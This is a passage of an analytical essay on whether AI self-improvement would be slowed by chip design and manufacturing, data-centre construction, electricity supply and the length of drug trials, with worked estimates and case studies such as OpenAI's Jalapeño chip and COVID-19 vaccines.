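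Reed's doubts about simulation are strongest where checking an answer is slow. Chan and colleagues expect that slow checking might hold AI back in fields such as biology. AI research is closer to programming, where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked. A company can test whether a new training method produces a better model without leaving the data centre. So Reed's argument gives little reason to think the software loop would stop, even if it is right about elections and drug design.

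Forethought replies that AI companies would have some real tasks for testing new continual learning methods. Reed partly agrees in a footnote, because a company like Anthropic can use its own programming, marketing and legal work. These tasks are less varied than those in the whole economy, but the company could use them to find out whether a method worked only in simulations.

Forethought expects data to slow the software loop in two ways. First, companies now improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts, and once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples from scratch. Second, AI has learned today's methods from millions of articles and programs that people wrote. When it invents a new method, no such material will exist, so it may understand that method less well than today's.

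Forethought argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same amount, so each step can still be quicker than the last. In the earlier example, if every doubling took 50% longer, ten doublings would take about 40 months instead of 27, but each would still be faster than the one before. This depends on the slowdown factor staying constant. If it grew by a quarter with each doubling, it would exactly cancel the acceleration. Forethought's reasons for expecting a constant factor are plausible, but nobody has measured it.

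Outside AI research, too, better learning methods would remove only some of the delay. Reed doubts that an AI could design a superior military drone from start to finish without getting advice from the front line or seeing its first prototypes crash. A very efficient learner might need to see only two or three crashes, but someone would still have to build and fly the drones.

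## Chips, data centres and electricity

Forecasts of a software explosion usually hold the number of chips fixed to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the supply of computing power has in fact grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of AI chips roughly doubles each year, which suggests that better chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.65.

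AI could speed up hardware growth by designing better chips and by helping people build more chip factories, data centres and power plants. This hardware loop responds more slowly than the software loop, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the longest delays will be in producing more chips.

### One chip from design to use

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a useful case because the company used AI to design it and has published some dates. OpenAI did the core design with help from the chipmaker Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The chip is for running finished models (inference), not training new ones.

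Engineers start with the architecture, deciding how much of the chip will calculate, how much will store data and how the data will move. In layout, they place and connect the components. In verification, they check that the circuits work as intended, mostly by simulating them. They then send the finished design to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

The manufacturer makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits on a silicon wafer. Each layer sits on the one below, so the factory has to print them in order. If a chip had 80 layers and each took a day, the wafer would spend 80 days in the factory even if half the machines stood idle. Workers then cut the wafer into chips and package them with memory. Engineers test the first samples, check that the factory can produce the chip reliably in volume (production qualification), and then install the chips in a data centre.

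OpenAI (2026) counts nine months from the chip's initial design to tape-out. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counts about 16 months from the team's first hiring in mid-2024, which puts tape-out around November 2025. Samples were running in the laboratory by late June 2026, and OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of the year.

| Stage | What mainly holds it up | Time for Jalapeño |
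|---|---|---|
| Architecture, layout, verification | Labour | 9 or 16 months |
| Masks, factory, packaging | Waiting time, equipment | At most about 8 months |
| Testing and qualification | Labour, waiting time | About 6 months |
| Installation | Labour, equipment, permission | From the end of 2026 |

### What AI has sped up in chip design

*'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the typical chip development time. The figures of nine and 16 months differ mostly because they start the count at different points. A company that already has a team can reasonably leave out the time spent hiring, but a newcomer to chip design can't.

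Neither figure measures AI's contribution alone. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close collaboration between its own software and hardware engineers, and nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. The companies disclosed few details when they announced the chip in June (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*).

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's models explored ways of building the circuits, shortened the rounds of measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted on the chip. In November 2026 OpenAI said that its models had also improved designs for RISC-V processor cores, which follow an open standard, and that it was applying the same approach to hardware from the chipmaker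 AMD.

AI also helped after tape-out. A new chip needs software that spreads each model's calculations across it efficiently. OpenAI's engineers had not originally planned for three models, but they used AI to get them running well on the chip within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

Amdahl's law can be used to estimate how much the whole chip cycle could shorten if design were faster. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, its chip will first be used about 14 months after tape-out.

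| Start of the count | Design (months) | After tape-out (months) | Total (months) | Speedup if design were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design (OpenAI) | 9 | 14 | 23 | 1.6 |
| First hiring (SemiAnalysis) | 16 | 14 | 30 | 2.1 |

Design therefore takes up between 39% and 53% of the cycle. If a typical design takes 18 months, as the claim of halving implies, OpenAI's faster design shortened the cycle from 32 months to 23, a speedup of 1.4 times. These figures slightly understate how much AI can speed up the cycle, because the other 14 months include some programming and analysis that AI also speeds up.

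More careful verification might save as much time as faster design. If engineers find a serious fault in the first samples, they have to correct the design and send it through the factory again, which could take another eight months for a chip like Jalapeño. An AI system that caught the fault before tape-out would save nearly as much time as one that eliminated the nine-month design stage.

Companies also overlap the development of successive chips. In August 2026, before Jalapeño had gone into use, OpenAI was already well into developing a second generation and had started on a third. With this overlap, a company can release a new chip every year even if each takes two years to develop. But the engineers designing the second chip can learn only from laboratory tests of the first, not from a year of running it at scale.

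### Better chips as a substitute for more building

A better chip design can also reduce how much people have to build. In OpenAI's tests on three publicly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, at peak output, as the leading systems it was compared with. SemiAnalysis likewise found that, on several such models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the firm had been able to test. Changing its chips might therefore let a data centre do at least 50% more work with the same electricity supply.

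The gain for a whole site could be different, because OpenAI divided each chip's output by its official power rating, which leaves out cooling and other equipment. An inference chip also helps with only part of AI research. A company could use it to run more AI researchers, but would still need other chips to train the models in their experiments.

### Building the factories

Designing a chip takes much less time than building a factory to make it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, began building a factory in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022 and started mass production in December 2024, about 32 months later. Its first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to late 2024.

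Labour explains part of the gap. Crews in Kumamoto worked around the clock, while TSMC blamed delays in Arizona on a shortage of people who knew how to install its equipment. But Arizona also makes much more advanced chips, so the two cases don't show how much time better staffing alone would have saved.

Both factories also needed machines that few companies can make. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. An AI system could tell many new workers how to install one, but they would still have to wait for ASML to deliver it.

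### Building the data centres

Construction times for data centres vary far more. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the largest sites with satellite images and permits. Its figures range from just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

The best-known example of a data centre built quickly is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. According to BOND, an investment firm, xAI had been told to expect 24 months and took 122 days. It saved a lot of that time by using a former Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building. Meta has also avoided ordinary construction, by housing chips in large tents in Ohio.

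Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, took longer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the first working AI building to June 2025, 20 months later. Another building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch AI saw no clear signs of full operation until May 2026. Satellite images can't show whether that building was waiting for cooling equipment, chips or customers.

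When Epoch AI has no better information, it allows 150 days after a data centre's roof is finished to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network before the site starts operating. Much of this is labour, and companies have good reason to speed it up, because leaving computing hardware unused for a few months is very expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that each gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

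Residents can stop a data centre project that has money, workers and chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. The map lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested or blocked, or that companies have cancelled. It also shows 96 large sites running or under construction, so opposition has not stopped the expansion overall.

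### Supplying the electricity

Electricity can take longer to secure than anything else. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives about five years for a typical solar, wind or battery project in the United States, including permits, grid connection studies and construction. New transmission lines take about ten years, and the backlog for gas turbines runs into the early 2030s. The utility AEP Ohio had to pause new data centre connections because data centres were being built faster than the power supply could grow.

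xAI got round the problem in Memphis by bringing in mobile gas turbines within months instead of waiting for a larger grid connection. Local groups objected that it was running them without the necessary air permits. The fast case thus depended on turbines that somebody had already made, and on not waiting for permission.

These delays have different remedies. AI could do much of the engineering analysis in a grid study, and a utility could change the order in which it handles applications. Turbine backlogs come from a shortage of factory output, so clearing them takes more shifts, more suppliers and eventually more factories. Better planning won't necessarily settle a neighbour's objection, because the neighbour disagrees about what should happen.

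### Horinger and Colossus 2

China has abundant energy and builds quickly, so it is a test of whether those are enough to expand AI computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Researchers used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on Horinger's roofs. From the heat those units could remove, they estimated that four buildings could run 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming that each chip went into use four months after it was sold.

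The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together they provide as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, though anything from 36,000 to 141,000 is plausible. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's percentage to about 5.5%.

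Part of the gap comes from the quality of the chips, and the rest from their number. An Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times. If Huawei had replaced every 910C with a B300, Horinger would have had roughly 260,000 H100-equivalents, still only 18% of Colossus 2.

One site is weak evidence about a country, because a company can spread its chips over many places. The Horinger site had used only about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Total production is more informative. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They say American export controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of catching up.

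The shortage extends several steps up the supply chain. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then each chip's performance will matter more, because Huawei has to use older manufacturing processes. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, which partly substitutes for better machines, but the first AI chip made this way won't arrive until 2030.

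Imports would ease China's chip shortage much sooner than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. The shortage therefore depends partly on whether a foreign government allows the sales. If it doesn't, China is limited by a lack of equipment, which neither cheap electricity nor a large workforce can fix quickly.

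### How much better-directed people could help

AI-directed human labour looks most promising for data centres. xAI was quoted 24 months and took 122 days, a sixth of the time. The quote may have been cautious and the existing building helped, but a gap that large suggests that better organisation could remove a lot of delay from ordinary projects. Pulling cables and mounting racks are also easier to teach than most laboratory work.

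AI direction of workers could ease the shortage of experienced installers seen at chip factories in Arizona. It would do less to speed up deliveries of machinery, unless AI also helped the suppliers and their own suppliers to expand. Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, but new factories would open ten times as often only if that gain held along the whole supply chain.

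The time a chip spends in the factory is harder to shorten. Suppose that, of Jalapeño's 14 months after tape-out, seven were spent on labour and seven on waiting. With instant design and labour four times as fast, the 23-month cycle would fall to 8.75 months, a 2.6-fold speedup. Even with instant labour, it would take seven months. Engineers could shorten the wait by inventing a process with fewer or faster steps, but they would have to test it on real wafers.

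### How far the software loop can run first

New hardware arrives so slowly that much depends on what AI can achieve before it comes. In the earlier example, the first doubling in the quality of algorithms took six months, and each later doubling took four fifths as long as the one before. At that pace, algorithms would become 64 times better in about 22 months, just before a chip whose design began on the first day went into use. The thousandfold improvement would arrive before a new factory opened, even one built as fast as Kumamoto's.

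The supply of chips would grow during those months anyway. If the trend since 2022 continued, the world would have about nine times as much computing power after 22 months, mostly from chips and factories that people had designed without much help from AI. So the software loop would get more hardware well before the hardware loop had sped up.

Hardware matters more if software gets harder to improve. If each doubling took 25% longer than the last, algorithms would improve only eightfold in 23 months, while computing power would grow almost tenfold. Hardware would then contribute at least as much as software, and a delay in supplying electricity or memory would noticeably slow AI self-improvement. Such a delay would matter even earlier if research labour substitutes for computing power as poorly as some of the estimates suggest.

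80,000 Hours considers the evidence stronger for the hardware loop than for the software loop. More chips earn more revenue, which pays for still more chips. This is already happening, with the leading AI companies' computing power growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. In the past, each doubling of investment in chips also yielded about five times as much computing power.

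But those gains came over decades, and money can't buy turbines that haven't been built yet. According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect the hardware loop to dominate generally expect AI's effects to accelerate over 5 to 20 years, rather than in a burst of 3 to 12 months. Even at the pace of TSMC's Arizona factory, 20 years is enough time to build five factories one after another, each using what engineers learned from the last.

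## Cancer treatments and other drugs

Engineers can measure how well a new chip works within weeks of it leaving the factory, but cancer researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover, relapse or die, which can take years. This delay is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon cure cancer, but it doesn't slow the software loop.

### From target to approval

Researchers usually start by choosing a target, a molecule in the body that they want the drug to act on. In cancer it is often a protein that makes tumour cells divide. Chemists look for a compound that binds to the target, improve it over many rounds of the design loop, and test it in cells and animals. They then need permission to test it in people.

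In most other fields, phase 1 volunteers are healthy. Cancer drugs are often too toxic to give to healthy people, so doctors test them on small groups of patients, watching each group for side effects before giving the next a higher dose. If each dose level took two months, six would take a year, however many hospitals took part.

BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, studied how drugs moved through trials between 2011 and 2020.

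| Stage | Average time, all drugs | Share that moves on, all drugs | Share that moves on, cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 49% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 25% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 48% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | 92% |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 7.9% | 5.3% |

OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development and 12 to 15 years for the whole process, including the laboratory work. On those figures, an AI system that instantly found a perfect-looking drug candidate would make the process only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast.

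Only part of the 10.5 years is waiting time. A phase 1 trial typically lasts several months, but the average drug spends 2.3 years in phase 1. Companies spend much of the rest writing protocols, negotiating with hospitals, finding patients, analysing results and deciding whether to pay for the next trial. More staff or better organisation could shorten all of these steps.

### Why a survival trial has to wait

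Suppose a phase 3 trial asks whether patients live longer on a new drug than on the standard treatment. On the first day everyone is alive, so the two groups look the same. They begin to differ only as patients die, which is why statisticians plan such trials around a number of deaths. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula is

$$d = \frac{4(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{(\ln h)^2} \approx \frac{42}{(\ln h)^2}$$

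Here d is the number of deaths needed. The hazard ratio, h, is a patient's risk of dying at any moment on the new drug divided by the risk on the standard treatment. The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real effect.

A drug that cuts the risk of death by a quarter has an h of 0.75, so the trial needs about 508 deaths. It reaches that number after 14 months if half the patients on the standard treatment die within a year, and after 71 months if half of them survive for five years. Both figures assume that 1,000 patients join on the same day and that their risk stays constant over time.

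Recruiting more patients shortens the wait. With 5,000 patients instead of 1,000, the slower trial would reach 508 deaths in about 11 months. But it would show only what the drug did in those 11 months. Some treatments stop working when the tumour becomes resistant, and others start to help only after a delay, so a short trial could mislead doctors about both. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, points out that no amount of computing can make a disease progress faster to show sooner whether a drug worked.

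### The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of fast design followed by slower testing. China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, authorised it on 18 December. It had authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech a week earlier.

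| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | 18% |
| First human dose to start of phase 3 | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Phase 3 to final efficacy analysis | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | 37% |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5% |

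Designing the vaccine instantly would have cut the total from 342 days to 340. Developers had the right design in January and spent the next 11 months making the vaccine, testing it and getting permission to use it.

The design took only two days because researchers had spent years before the pandemic learning how to deliver mRNA into cells and how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. An AI system might shorten that kind of research for a disease that scientists understand less well, and so save far more than two days.

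Moderna's vaccine went from first human dose to authorisation in about nine months, roughly a fourteenth of the average in BIO's figures. Moderna started phase 2 and then phase 3 while doctors were still following the first volunteers, instead of finishing each phase before planning the next. The US government paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, which saved months but would have wasted money if the vaccine had failed. The FDA also granted an emergency authorisation, 409 days before full approval.

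The trial still involved some waiting. Volunteers had their two injections four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second. Enough volunteers also had to catch the virus. By the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill. With about 30,000 volunteers and a virus spreading quickly, the trial reached that total in four months. In a cancer vaccine trial, researchers would have to wait for tumours to return, which happens much more slowly.

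### How AI-designed drugs have fared

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Neither of the two leading candidates could have been fully approved by early December, because one had only just entered phase 3 and the FDA's decision on the other is due in 2027.

The first is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate molecules that block it. The company chose a candidate drug in February 2021. It says getting from the target to the candidate took about 18 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years.

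In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but the highest-dose group had only 18 people, and the true average gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 186 millilitres.

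IntuitionLabs reports that phase 3 began on 7 July 2026. Each patient takes part for 52 weeks, according to PharmaVoice, so the trial can't finish before the second half of 2027. Phase 3 started 65 months after Insilico chose the compound. If the 18 months of design had taken no time, the drug would have reached phase 3 only about 1.3 times as fast.

The other contender is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought for $4 billion. In June 2026 it beat a rival pill, Sotyktu, in a head-to-head phase 3 trial (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). Zasocitinib's phase 3 trials had nearly 3,000 participants (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). By mid-March 2027, the FDA should decide whether to approve it (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

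People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger began work on it around 2016 and chose a target that other researchers had already shown to matter in psoriasis. They relied heavily on free energy perturbation, which uses physics to calculate how a small change to a molecule would affect how tightly it binds to a protein. But most people now use "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data. Whichever way it is classified, the drug will have taken about 11 years to reach a regulatory decision, so it is evidence that computers can help design a good molecule but not that they shorten drug development as a whole.

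Other AI-designed or AI-selected drugs have failed or disappointed. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reported that Exscientia was winding down a trial of its cancer drug EXS-21546, that its partner Sumitomo had abandoned another drug, and that BenevolentAI's dermatitis drug had fallen short in a trial. PharmaVoice also reported that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS didn't get past phase 1 and that Recursion had two setbacks. These failures mean little by themselves, because most ordinary drugs fail too.

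*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the historical average for that phase. Only about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is close to the historical average. The phase 2 figure comes from only ten molecules, four of which succeeded, so the true rate could easily be 15% or 70%.

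Better phase 1 results alone would still be worth having. If 85% of drugs passed phase 1 instead of 52%, and nothing else in BIO's table changed, about 13% would win approval instead of 7.9%. Pearlman is more pessimistic and concludes that, since phase 1 mainly tests safety, AI has improved the design of molecules but not the choice of what they should do.

### Why failures in phase 2 cost the most

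Andreas Bender, Shaywitz and colleagues examined this problem in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. Shaywitz says they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of drug development, and found that better clinical success, especially around phase 2, had the greatest effect. In an essay for the OECD, Szalay presents an earlier version of the calculation, which compares the effects of cutting each phase's failure rate or cost by 20%.

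BIO's figures for cancer show why. For each drug approved, about 19 drugs enter phase 1, 9 enter phase 2 and 2.3 enter phase 3. In the table, a phase 1 trial costs 1 unit, a phase 2 trial 3 and a phase 3 trial 10. These costs are invented, but they rise with each phase because later trials are larger.

| Change | Phase 1 trials per approval | Phase 2 trials per approval | Phase 3 trials per approval | Total cost |
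|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 70 |
| A fifth fewer failures in phase 1 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 66 |
| A fifth fewer failures in phase 2 | 11.8 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 52 |
| A fifth fewer failures in phase 3 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 57 |

Phase 2 has the highest failure rate, and each drug that fails there has already incurred the cost of phase 1. Cutting phase 2 failures by a fifth saves about a quarter of the total cost, five times as much as the same reduction in phase 1 failures.

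AI companies have nevertheless worked mostly on earlier stages. Shaywitz explains that they have plenty of data there and can quickly check a prediction. Databases list more than a million compounds that act on some biological target, but companies have brought only thousands of drugs to market. A compound that binds well may still harm the patient, have no effect on the disease or fail to reach the right tissue.

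Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who founded the drug company insitro, blames a lack of knowledge about disease. She argues that researchers are getting good at designing drugs to act on a chosen target, but often choose the wrong target. More computing wouldn't solve this if nobody has made the necessary measurements. Shaywitz notes that the hundreds of millions of readings from single cells cover relatively few kinds of cell and few of the changes that a drug might cause.

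This is Kelly's point about missing information, and phase 2 results are the best evidence for it in this field. But Koller's own review shows that drugs also fail for reasons other than the choice of target. Some fail because too little of the compound reaches the target, or because the trial was badly planned. AI could help with both problems without any new discovery about the disease.

### More candidates than trials can test

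If AI lowers the cost of producing drug candidates before it improves their quality, it could lengthen the queue for trials. Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who expects AI to succeed eventually, predicted in an October 2026 essay that this would make the industry less productive for the next three to five years.

According to Pearlman, AI models learn from known biology and work best close to it, so small companies can now produce many good molecules for the same popular targets. Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide for each of the top eight targets. He expects these programmes to compete for toxicity testing, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and many to lose to existing treatments. Koller found similar crowding in 2024, when 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings.

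The recent record fits his prediction. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development has roughly doubled in about a decade, while the FDA still approves around 50 new ones a year. Formation Bio has a commercial interest in arguing that trials are the bottleneck, since it uses AI to speed them up, but the approval figures come from the FDA.

Even so, trials may not be close to running out of cancer patients. Giani (2026) notes in *The Oncology Advantage* that more than 2.1 million Americans will receive a cancer diagnosis in 2026. Only about 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial. Many of the others live far from a hospital that runs one, or no doctor invites them. These barriers are largely due to a shortage of staff and organisation, which AI could ease by matching patients to trials. But trials for rare cancers, or for drugs that suit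 one patient in a hundred, do face a shortage of patients.

Competition is not always wasteful, either. Booth accepts that the best drug may emerge from a crowded field and that patients may benefit even if investors lose money. Zasocitinib, for example, beat a pill that works on the same target.

### Stronger drugs and shorter trials

Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. A weak effect is hard to distinguish from chance, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect it. He expects AI to design drugs with much larger effects, which would pass trials more quickly. He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months, and thinks even that was too slow.

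The formula for survival trials supports him. A trial needs only 88 deaths to detect the effect of a drug that halves the risk of death, compared with 508 for one that cuts it by a quarter.

| Median survival on the standard treatment | Cut in the risk of death | Deaths needed | Length of a trial with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A quarter | 508 | 14 months |
| 1 year | Half | 88 | 2 months |
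| 5 years | A quarter | 508 | 71 months |
| 5 years | Half | 88 | 11 months |

Alternatively, researchers could test the stronger drug against the faster-growing cancer with only 200 patients and finish in about 14 months. These times don't include recruitment, which often takes a year or more.

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, went from its first patient in June 1998 to FDA approval in May 2001, less than three years later. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. But researchers had first noticed the abnormal chromosome behind this leukaemia in 1960. Most of the time between that discovery and approval passed before anyone had a drug to test, while scientists worked out what caused the disease. If AI could shorten that stage for other cancers, it would save decades.

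Prostate cancer shows how a slow disease can delay the testing of even a strong drug. Between November 2011 and January 2014, about 1,900 men joined the abiraterone comparison in the British trial STAMPEDE. The drug cut the risk of death by 37%, a large effect in cancer, but the results didn't come out until June 2017. By then 446 men had died. The formula requires about 200 deaths for a drug that strong, so the researchers might have had an answer sooner. They had planned the trial to detect a 25% cut because they couldn't know in advance how well the drug would work.

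Trials also have to look for harm, which is no easier to detect when a drug works well. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, doctors need to treat about 3,000 people. If the side effect takes five years to appear, they also need to follow those patients for five years. For a deadly cancer, regulators often accept this uncertainty and ask companies to keep studying the drug after approval. They are less willing to do so when patients already have good treatments.

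### Earlier signs that a drug works

Researchers can avoid waiting for deaths if they find a surrogate, an earlier measurement that predicts survival. In cancer, common surrogates are whether the tumour shrinks and how long it takes to start growing again. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell a drug on such evidence while they run further trials.

Surrogate measures can shorten trials by years, but they can also wrongly suggest that a drug helps patients. In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it roughly doubled the time before the disease got worse. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) looked at 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that were more than five years old. Further trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer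 or better in only 20 cases. This doesn't mean the other drugs were all useless, because some of their trials were unfinished or measured only another surrogate.

Recursion is testing a drug, REC-4881, that has the same problem. It is for people with an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of growths in the bowel, which can turn into cancer. AI identified the drug's mechanism as promising for the condition, and Recursion licensed the drug from Takeda. PharmaVoice reports that the growths shrank or became fewer by a median of 43% over three months. Doctors can measure that quickly, but finding out how many cancers the drug prevents would take much longer.

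AI might find better surrogates by searching scans, blood tests and tumour samples for patterns that people have missed. Researchers would still have to show that a pattern predicts survival, and for that they need data on patients whose survival is already known. Past trials sometimes provide it. In 2024 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously to accept a new surrogate for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, based on counting the few cancer cells left after treatment. Two research groups had made the case for it by pooling data from many earlier trials.

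Old records are less helpful for a drug that works in a new way, because the surrogate may not predict survival for that drug. Shaywitz, who worked on such measures at Merck, recalls that a company wanted a lot of evidence for a surrogate before it would cancel a project based on it. Regulators ask for even more. Validating a surrogate also brings little profit, since competitors benefit too, and Shaywitz suggests that charities and governments may have to pay for it.

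### Better predictions of who will benefit

Fewer drugs would fail in patients if researchers had better models of human disease. These could be clumps of human tissue grown in a laboratory, or computer models trained on how patients' cells respond to drugs. Koller thinks a model that reliably predicts how one disease responds to one type of treatment would be enough to improve a trial, even without a complete model of human biology.

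Cancer research gives reason not to expect too much from laboratory models. Scientists have grown human tumours in mice for decades, yet cancer drugs still fail more often than other drugs. Jack Scannell, who co-wrote the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper, has argued that feeding AI data from a poor model only produces wrong answers faster.

Selecting patients by their biology has a better record. BIO found that 15.9% of drug programmes entering phase 1 were eventually approved when they used a biological marker to choose patients, compared with 7.6% of those that didn't. Companies therefore needed about 6 candidates per approval instead of 13. Part of the difference may be because markers exist mainly for diseases that scientists already understand well. That also supports Koller, who wants researchers to use AI to understand more diseases this well. Doing so would require fewer trials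 and save money, but each successful drug would still take about as long to develop.

### Reforming trials

Many of the delays come from rules and organisation. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that billions spent on faster laboratory research won't help if trials remain slow. Teslo compares this to housing, where builders have had the technology for decades but political choices keep homes expensive. Someone from an AI company replied that AI would soon be persuasive enough to overcome political obstacles. Even if AI changed the rules, doctors would still have to follow patients for long enough to see a treatment's effects.

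The founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance Project, writing in Asimov Press, calls for more trials, faster trials, and more learning from each one. Critics reply that easier trials would expose more patients to harmful drugs, and that researchers should concentrate on finding better drugs first. More trials may help researchers find those drugs, because early trials in people provide the data about human biology that AI lacks. Australia already lets many early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator.

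The RECOVERY trial in Britain showed how quickly a simple trial can run. It used ordinary hospital staff and short forms, and its one main outcome was whether patients with COVID-19 were alive after 28 days. Investigators enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020 and announced 89 days later that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Cancer trials could copy the short forms and quick enrolment, but few could use an outcome measured after only 28 days.

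If companies and regulators halved the time for phase 1, phase 2 and the final review, but phase 3 took as long as before, BIO's averages suggest that the path to approval would shorten from 10.5 years to about 6.9, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Halving the review alone would save only about eight months. AI could do part of the paperwork, but Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), fears that it will help only with such tasks and not with the hard work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients.

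### Vaccines made for one patient

Personalised cancer vaccines could reduce the number of trials in another way. Moderna and Merck are developing one called intismeran autogene. After surgeons remove a tumour, a laboratory reads its DNA, and an algorithm picks up to 34 mutations that the immune system might recognise. Moderna then spends several weeks making an mRNA vaccine against them. Patients receive it with Keytruda, an existing drug that helps the immune system attack tumours.

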